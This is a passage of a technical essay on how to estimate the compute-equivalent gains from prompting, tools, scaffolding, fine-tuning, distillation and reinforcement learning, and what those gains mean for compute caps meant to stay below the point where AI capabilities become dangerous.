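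Scores flatten near the top of a test, even if models are still improving. If the answer key has errors, for example, even a perfect model will miss those questions, and a straight-line fit will understate the gain. A sigmoid corrects for the flattening but is very sensitive to small score differences there. With k = 2, a rise from 50% to 60% is a CEG of 1.6, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a CEG of 18, which would drop to 8 if the final score were 98%. If the ordinary models have also reached the top, the baseline is flat again and the CEG is meaningless.

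Contamination, where test questions turn up in the training data, usually makes the CEG too high, because fine-tuning data for a skill is more likely than general text to contain questions about it. Lightman and colleagues removed the MATH problems they found in their maths data, but could not rule out rephrased copies. They expect any leak to affect all their methods about equally. On more than 200 questions from exams published after they had collected their pre-training data, the process verifier beat the outcome verifier by 72.9% to 63.8%, so contamination probably doesn't explain the advantage of process supervision. Developers can also inflate scores without any leak by tuning a model to the style of a benchmark. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* thinks that this makes later models look more efficient than they are, and that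 contamination is probably a smaller factor.

Having few data points has no particular direction. It widens the uncertainty, and a single figure such as "about 8" hides that.

Extrapolation is harder to judge. By the 6·N·T formula, PaLM 8B took about 4 × 10²² FLOP to train, and 1,200,000 times that is nearly 5 × 10²⁸. A compute-optimal run of that size would need more than 400 trillion tokens, some 40 times what Davidson and colleagues guess GPT-4 was trained on. Epoch AI notes that when the CEG is very large, the implied run may be purely hypothetical because there isn't enough text for it, and that using synthetic text would probably change how scores grow. The CEG is too high if ordinary models would have improved faster at larger scales than the extrapolation assumes, and too low if they would have levelled off.

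The baseline models also improved for reasons other than compute, which makes the CEG too low. Later GPT models, for example, had better pre-training methods as well as more compute. A curve fitted to them overstates the effect of compute, so an enhancement seems to be worth less compute than it is. Epoch AI mentions this risk for its estimate of reasoning models. That estimate also includes the effect of the longer time reasoning models spend on each answer, which raises the figure.

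The gain may also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the CEG as a function f(C), where a developer with the better method needs only C / f(C) to match an ordinary model trained with C. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the comparison concerns pre-training. But Davidson and colleagues also found that larger models often gain more from post-training enhancements, so a CEG measured at 10²³ FLOP may understate the gain at an onset near 10²⁶ FLOP.

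All of these estimates depend on knowing C, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Davidson and colleagues could only estimate that ChatGPT used between 4 and 24 times the compute of the small model they compared it with. In 2025 Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models and too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. In 2026 an Epoch AI newsletter reported that training compute is often unknown and that public figures for post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend. Outsiders therefore usually have to guess C to estimate a CEG for a new closed model.

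### From school maths to a dangerous capability

The assessor cares about month-long AI research rather than school problems. Process supervision works well in maths partly because people can tell whether a step is right. In much laboratory work or open-ended research, nobody knows that until much later. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their result extends beyond maths. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks in its collection, but most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit the training of reasoning models best.

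A gain may also be larger on the dangerous task than on the test. Someone who wants a model to plan a chemical synthesis can fine-tune it for that task, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could train verifiers on instructions for biological experiments. Some enhancements allow a model to do things that no model could do alone, such as operating laboratory equipment. In those cases, no amount of pre-training alone would reach p*, so the CEG does not exist and the assessor would have to estimate the onset for the enhanced system directly.

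Training compute may also be a poor unit for some abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) breaks benchmark scores down into a few underlying factors and finds that only one of them rises clearly with pre-training compute. If a dangerous skill depends mostly on the other factors, then b, which the calculation divides by, is close to zero. The paper also finds that the scores of models without post-training often don't rise with compute across model families, so a curve through them may have no sensible C′.

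Measuring an enhancement's gain in a dangerous capability would require tasks that experts accept as parts of that capability, chosen before anyone sees the results and kept out of training data. The tasks should range from easy to very hard, so that the weakest unenhanced model scores well above 0% and the strongest enhanced one well below 100%. The models should come from one family, in several sizes and with known training compute, and the largest should be near the compute at which the danger is suspected to begin. Where an unenhanced model can't attempt a task at all, the comparison could start from a model with a basic scaffold. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar for agents, comparing one scaffold with another.

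The number of attempts has to be the same with and without the enhancement, and it should match the number a malicious user could make. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reinforcement learning helped less when the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle than when it had one. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning broadly reduces how much language models gain from repeated attempts. So a CEG measured on one attempt would overstate the gain for an attacker who can try a hundred times and check the results.

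Some researchers have trained the models needed instead of using the curve. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compared the compute needed to reach the same loss by training a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, with and without various improvements. This is the cleanest way to find C′, but near 10²⁶ FLOP only a few companies could afford it. A cap would also forbid the largest runs, so researchers would have to take the measurement before the cap took effect or use existing models.

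Long tasks are also expensive to write and grade, so a benchmark may have 50 of them instead of 500. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points. At the slope from the verification example, that is 0.8 of an OOM, nearly as large as the gain Davidson and colleagues calculated there.

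## Estimating the gain from prompting, tools and scaffolding

Prompting, tools and scaffolding are the cheapest ways to improve a finished model, because they change its parameters slightly or not at all. Anyone who can run the model can use them, including people who could never afford to train one. In 2023, researchers estimated that several of these techniques improved a model as much as increasing its training compute tenfold or more. In experiments from 2026, some models gained a lot and others gained nothing, depending mostly on what they could already do without help.

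### The estimates from 2023

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in front of a question so that the model follows their form. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The written steps work as a kind of memory, because the model takes them as input when it produces each new word. Neither technique needs training, but both make the text longer, so each answer takes more compute.

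Tools do work that language models do badly. Toolformer is a model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It writes a request in the middle of its answer, ordinary software carries out the request and inserts the result, and the model continues. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 0.1% of the compute used in the original training and about nine hours of work for one A100 chip. On tests of facts, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On question answering, it beat a model that had taken 7 times as much. OpenAI's WebGPT works similarly, but its only tool is a web browser.

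Scaffolds organise many calls to the same model. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model propose several next steps, tries them out, gives the model the results, and goes back to the most promising branch when an attempt fails. Davidson and colleagues put the gains and costs of all these techniques on one scale:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) | One-time compute, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
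|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on one language test, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | Above 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS | Above 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times as much |

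These estimates are lower bounds, so the true gains on those tests could be higher. But some may be too high because the larger models in the comparison were poorly trained, as the lower re-estimate for chain of thought in the previous section suggests. The gains are also narrower than those from more pre-training. A calculator makes a weak model reliable at arithmetic but doesn't improve its chemistry, while more pre-training tends to improve both.

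The extra compute per answer is not an obstacle for someone who needs only a few answers. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Eighty times that is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, well within the assessor's budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP per attempt. Some of the gain from LATS probably comes from this extra compute, and a user might get that part of the gain just as well by letting the model reason for longer.

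Developers have since trained much of this behaviour into their models. Reasoning models write out their working without a special prompt, and developers train many models to use tools during reinforcement learning. If the assessor bases her curve on a reasoning model, the curve already includes most of the gain that chain-of-thought prompting added in 2023.

### Scaffolds that strong models write for weaker ones

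Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, studied how much a scaffold can improve a small current model. They had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, without changing the weaker models' parameters. The test was 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want, such as whether someone who has left the room knows that an object has moved.

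Each strong model, called a builder, got the rules of the task, a demonstration of how to call the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full test, which the builder had never seen. They did this 72 times with different builders, coding environments and weaker models.

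GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 48.8% of the questions correctly with a plain prompt and 76.3% on average with a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds written for it helped. The 91% in the paper's abstract is from the best single run. The full-size GPT-5.4 reached only 61.9% without a scaffold, so a typical scaffold raised accuracy more than switching to the larger model did. By the bounding method, the CEG must be at least the ratio of the two models' training compute, but that ratio isn't public.

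Some of the gain came from fixing avoidable mistakes, which makes it a weaker measure of ability. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% and 41.2% on two benchmarks that offer only two possible answers, no better than guessing. Every scaffold enforced a fixed answer format, and most had special handling for questions that ask for the least likely answer instead of the most likely.

The weaker model often didn't answer the questions itself, because builders found patterns in the benchmarks and wrote ordinary code that worked out the answers. Scaffolds whose code handled more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. One scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote in about 1,300 lines of Python, answered 99% of the questions through code or fixed rules and scored 90.3%. That score mostly reflects what GPT-5.5 could put into the code.

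A weak model can get a good part of the gain without help from a stronger one. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, its score rose by 17 to 22 points, compared with 27 to 31 when other models wrote them. Scaffolds that forced chain-of-thought reasoning scored less than one point higher than those that didn't, although this compares different scaffolds and isn't a controlled test.

A stronger model, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, gained much less, rising from 76.1% to an average of 87.1% with a scaffold. Nearly all of the improvement came from the one benchmark where it had been guessing. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold made the model worse, mostly where it had already been doing well. Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the gain and the model's room for improvement on each benchmark. That is partly arithmetic, because a model that starts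 at 98% can't gain more than 2 points. The losses are better evidence that unnecessary structure can hurt performance.

### Strong agents and added structure

MLE-bench is closer to month-long AI research than story questions are. It gives an agent the data from past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a task, and compares the agent's entry with the human competitors' entries. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) used MLE-bench to find out which parts of a harness help. Every agent had one A100 GPU and, in the main comparisons, 24 hours.

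The researchers started with a model that could only write a program as text and read the error message if it failed. Then they gave it files and a command line, so it could look at the data, run code and fix its own mistakes. Adding these tools had the largest effect they measured, and it helped weak models as well as strong ones.

The further additions did little to help. Four ways of choosing which earlier solution to build on differed by at most 2.7 percentile points, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. Running three agents in parallel didn't clearly help either. Three agents that could also message each other won medals in 33.3% of competitions, compared with 55.7% for one agent working alone.

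Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their simplest agent, a single long session with a few basic tools, with up to four published harnesses for each model. The table gives the average share of human entries that the simplest agent and the best published harness each beat.

| Model | Plain session | Best other harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.8% | 68.5% | −4.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 69.7% | 61.4% | −8.4 |
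| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.5% | 61.2% | +2.7 (within noise) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 42.9% | +10.5 |

The elaborate harnesses made the two strongest models worse and the weakest one better. For Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, the best harness closed about 40% of the gap to DeepSeek V4 Flash in a plain session. The pattern is less clear in medals, since Gemma's gain from the harness was within the noise. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of competitions in a plain session and in 47.1% with the best other harness.

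The researchers may have tuned the plain session better than its rivals because it was their own system, although they fixed several bugs in the other harnesses and tried alternative settings. Results can be sensitive to these settings. On ten competitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash with a harness called MLEvolve had a medal rate of zero at the highest reasoning effort and 25% at medium effort, because shorter reasoning left time for three times as many attempts. The researchers also mention a study by Sghaier and colleagues that found no significant improvement across 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses when the model stayed the same.

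Their explanation is that developers now train models to plan, run code and debug in one long session, work that the harnesses were designed to organise. This fits the results, but they didn't test it by comparing the same model before and after such training. If they are right, post-training now provides part of the gain that scaffolding used to provide, and an analyst who adds a full scaffolding gain to a full reinforcement-learning gain counts that part twice.

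### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A result from September 2026 seems to contradict this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with humans. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest model OpenAI had released scored 62.7% on these games under one harness and 99.9% under another.

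The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
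| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between requests. Under the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a summary (compaction). On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

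OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the tokens the model wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent with its finding.

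Mixing scores from the two harnesses can also make progress between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The stronger model gained at least as much from the change as the weaker one. In the sigmoid formula from the previous section, the gain in orders of magnitude is proportional to the change in L(p). That change is 1.4 for Sol and 3.7 for Astra at maximum effort, so for the same steepness k the harness was worth more than twice as many OOMs to Astra. The exact ratio means little, because the two tests used different sets of games and the formula is very sensitive near 100%. (At high effort, Astra's change would be 6.7.)

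This is compatible with the results on MLE-bench. The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, much as a command line gives a coding agent access to its files, but doesn't tell it how to search or split up the work. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes something they normally rely on. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies. A danger distribution should use the higher score, because someone trying to get the most out of a model would let it see its earlier reasoning.

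Strong models also build some of their own scaffolding. ARC Prize saw Astra write tools for each game in a separate setup where it could run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

### What a model can absorb from its scaffold

If developers can train a scaffold's benefits into a model, the gain from adding that scaffold afterwards will disappear. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) looked for the limits of this process in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They wrapped a model in a scaffold, recorded everything the two produced together, and trained a second model of the same size to produce the whole record in one go, without the scaffold.

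In the first experiments, tiny models with about 680,000 parameters completed strings of nested brackets and solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The scaffolds searched through possible moves and backtracked from dead ends. A student of the same size never matched the scaffolded model, even when the researchers varied the amount of data, its format and the length of training. Larger students came closer and in some settings overtook it. A student of the same size could match a much simpler scaffold, which only deleted the last few symbols after an error and had the model write them again. But that student still fell short on strings drawn from a different mix of brackets.

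Gai and colleagues then tried competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Their scaffold had the model write many solutions independently and combine them in groups until one was left. The model alone solved about 31% of the problems, and the scaffold raised this to 43.6% with 85 calls per problem. The student reached about 36%, so training captured less than half of the gain. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the scaffolded small model.

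The last comparison gives a rough estimate of the scaffold's gain. By the 6·N·T formula, a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 2.4 times as much compute to train as one with 1.7 billion on the same amount of text. So 85 calls to the small model helped less than a 2.4-fold increase in pre-training compute (0.4 OOMs) and training on the scaffold's records did together. This isn't a strict CEG, because the larger model had that extra training.

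They also give a mathematical reason why a model might be unable to absorb a scaffold. Suppose a scaffold must find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of N points with one-way links. It queries the model only about whether one point links directly to another, and keeps its own list of the points reached. This takes at most N² queries, or a million for a network of 1,000 points. Each query is a simple lookup, and the scaffold always gets the right answer.

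A student has to answer from the whole network at once. Gai and colleagues prove that no student can do this for every network if the student has a fixed number of layers, a size that grows only as a power of N, and written reasoning that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For 1,000 points, the input has about a million entries and its logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so the student could write some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. The proof assumes that NL ⊄ TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven. Roughly, this means that some problems that need very little memory are too hard for shallow circuits, and the theory treats such students as shallow circuits.

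The theorem doesn't apply to a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. In one of the experiments, on arithmetic with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or more steps did as well as a scaffolded one. Longer reasoning can therefore replace a scaffold on some tasks, but a scaffold may still help when the search is too long for one session.

A model already well trained for its task may also need a much larger scaffold to improve. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specially for Olympiad proofs, showed no clear gain from the same kind of scaffold with up to seven calls. It improved clearly only with a tree of 40 calls, whose full record would have been more than five times the maximum length usable for training the student.

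### Scaffolding gains for models below a cap

Giving a model a command line, files and a memory of its own work helps both weak and strong models, so an estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous should include these tools from the start. An estimate based on chat scores, or on a harness that discards the model's reasoning, will be too high. The 2026 results can't show by how many orders of magnitude, because the companies involved haven't published the training compute needed to convert the scores into a difference in compute.

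Detailed workflows and hand-written rules help weaker models most, so they are especially relevant under a training compute cap, which keeps new models small. The cap doesn't restrict these scaffolds because they use no training compute, and they can be as short as a thousand lines of code. Strong models that exist before the cap takes effect can write them, and anyone can copy the result. Under starting material, the assessor should therefore list the models available to write scaffolds as well as the weights that are public.

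For the same reason, scaffolding may not move every part of the curve by the same amount. Suppose the assessor drew her curve for models that have a command line and memory but no other scaffold. Suppose also that better workflows are worth a full OOM to models near 10²⁴ FLOP but only 0.2 OOMs to models near 10²⁶ (both numbers are invented). The probability that the onset lies below a cap of 10²⁴ then rises from 9% to 25%, while for a cap of 10²⁶ it rises only from 50% to 55%, so the stricter cap would lose more of its safety margin.

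How strongly this applies depends on the dangerous capability. A scaffold could get a fairly weak model through a procedure that someone can write out and check step by step, much as GPT-5.5's code answered the story questions. Month-long research is less likely to reduce to fixed rules, and a model that comes close to managing it would probably be strong enough to organise its own work. But MLE-bench tests only 24 hours of work, and its agents worked mostly within a single session. When Brilliantov and colleagues shrank GLM 5.2's context window (the text it can hold at once) from about a million tokens to 64,000, forcing it to keep summarising its own history, its medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50%. That difference is within the noise for 40 runs of each kind, but a month of work would require far more summarising, so better external memory could matter more there than on these tests.

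## Estimating the gain from fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters, so a cap on training compute can cover the compute they use. Until 2024 they usually used so little compared with pre-training that counting it made no difference. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning so fast that a few models now take more compute after pre-training than during it. An analyst needs to know the gain from each method and its share of the training compute, and both have changed a great deal in two years.

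### Learning from examples

Fine-tuning repeats the basic step of pre-training on a chosen set of examples. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly so that the right token becomes more likely. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, the same as in pre-training, so fine-tuning needs little compute only because it uses few tokens. Distillation works the same way, except that a stronger "teacher" model generates the examples. The "student" model learns to imitate the teacher's answers and often its written reasoning.

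OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early success of this kind of training. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on examples of people following instructions, trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.31% as much compute as pre-training. They estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many others.

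A gain of 3,900 would lower the assessor's middle guess for the danger onset from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is hard to believe. The flat-baseline problem probably explains why the gain is so large. A model that only continues text follows instructions badly at any size, so more pre-training hardly raises its score, and any improvement looks enormous when converted to compute. Many other tests showed no gain, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Anyone who wants a model's help with something dangerous needs it to follow instructions, so the assessor should assume from the start that the model has had this training and leave the 3,900 out of her estimate.

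A model can also produce its own training examples. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The process used 0.04% of the original training compute and had a CEG above 22 on a coding test. However, the comparison model had no fine-tuning for coding, so part of the gain may come from extra training on code.

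The best-known early case of distillation is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters. Its developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer about 6 million varied questions with detailed explanations, then trained Orca on the answers four times over. By the 6·N·T formula, this took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2.5% of the 8 × 10²² used in Orca's original training. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG of about 10, using the middle of their range for ChatGPT's compute.

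The estimate of 10 depends on a guess about ChatGPT and leaves out the teachers' compute. Davidson and colleagues also mention evidence that a student may improve only on the kinds of task in its training data, although Orca seemed remarkably general. Because the method needs a stronger teacher, a developer can't use it to improve the strongest existing model.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning, step by step

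Reinforcement learning can go further than imitation because it needs only a way to check answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for maths problems:

1. The training program picks 48 problems with known answers.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each final answer.
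3. A checker gives each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely.
6. The updated model starts again on new problems. The longest run repeated this about 7,400 times.

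If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score after step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it 0.01% of the time has only a 0.16% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that already succeeds sometimes, which usually means one with good pre-training. The coding company Cursor found that lower pre-training loss led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*).

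In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba, on 48,000 maths problems. They compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after on each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while all 16 answers from the trained model used binary search.

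About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be new, but 16 samples are too few to rule out that the original model occasionally used them. Either way, much of the gain seems to come from choosing good methods more often.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate is the fullest attempt to express this gain in units of pre-training compute. It is the source of the earlier example, in which o1's gain over GPT-4o on science questions was about 9. It compares GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, with four OpenAI reasoning models: o1-preview, o1 at medium and high reasoning effort, and o3 at high effort. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and a mock version of AIME, an American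 mathematics competition.

To check the result on another company's models, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 is 3.5 with some reasoning training. It tested 3.7 with extended thinking both on and off. The gains were similar to those for OpenAI's models, between 1 and 100 with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

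The Claude comparison also gives a rough way to separate the gain from better training from the gain from longer thinking. Epoch AI divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it, and found that the two parts contributed about equally. If the total gain were 10, each part would be a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

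A tenth of Epoch AI's benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. How easily a program can check the answers doesn't fully explain which scores improved. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute and had a reputation for good writing.

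Epoch AI describes its method as quite suspicious in several respects. Nobody outside the companies knows which model each reasoning model was built from, and o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain also varies with the test and with the thinking time allowed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

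The compute figures are uncertain too. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, which it inferred from benchmark scores because OpenAI had not released enough information. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the reasoning estimate used the same figures, Epoch AI built part of its curve from the kind of scores that the curve is supposed to predict.

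If the assessor drew her curve for models without reasoning training, a tenfold gain lowers her middle guess from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. With Epoch AI's range of gains, the new guess could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The training alone, at a factor of 3.2, would lower her guess to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rest of the reduction depends on how much inference compute her conditions allow.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

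Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 probably took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift towards post-training.

Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that took $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which lowers the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

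OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks competition left too little time, because reinforcement learning takes many experiments, runs more slowly on a larger model, and needs people to design good training tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that post-training produced all of the gains of those 18 months.

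Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-5 could have used up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training, about two thirds as much as for pre-training, without exceeding GPT-4.5's total. That margin is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o anywhere from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

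For a compute cap, the order of the two models matters more than the exact figures, because a cap set between their training compute totals would have allowed GPT-5 and banned GPT-4.5, the weaker model at many tasks. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run may have needed less compute partly because OpenAI had run so many experiments first, and estimates of danger-onset compute normally leave those experiments out.

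Epoch AI did not expect the drop in total training compute to last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up most of the total, and further growth would then raise the total again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in larger pre-training runs to the same cheaper methods and to a shortage of chips, and describes both causes as temporary.

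### How large the reinforcement-learning share has become

Companies rarely publish this share, but the available figures rise steeply:

| Model | Year | Post-training compute relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than 100% |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, comes from Khatri and colleagues, and the one for Grok 4 comes from a chart that its developer, xAI, showed at the launch. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model made by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor. Cursor reports that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model, but doesn't give either amount. Post-training compute can exceed pre-training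 compute more easily when the base model is small.

These shares depend on whether one counts chip time or operations, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, that is 1.8 × 10²² to 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% to 2.4% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3. The 3.75% is therefore probably a share of chip time, and applying it to FLOP would overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning by a factor of about 1.6 to 6.

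### Returns to more reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so he concludes that going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o1 and o3 roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

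Ord then converts the result into pre-training compute. Two earlier studies found that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. By his comparison, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would need a 1,000,000-fold increase to match the same 100-fold increase in pre-training. That is six orders of magnitude for two, or three for one. If s is the factor by which a developer scales up reinforcement learning, then

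CEG ≈ s^(1/3)

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then has only the same effect as a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training. At first, it still took less compute than getting the same gain from pre-training, because reinforcement learning started as a small part of the total. The table starts from a model whose reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Gain by Ord's rule | Gain if the extra compute went to pre-training |
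|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 10 times | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 times | 101 | 22 | 100 |

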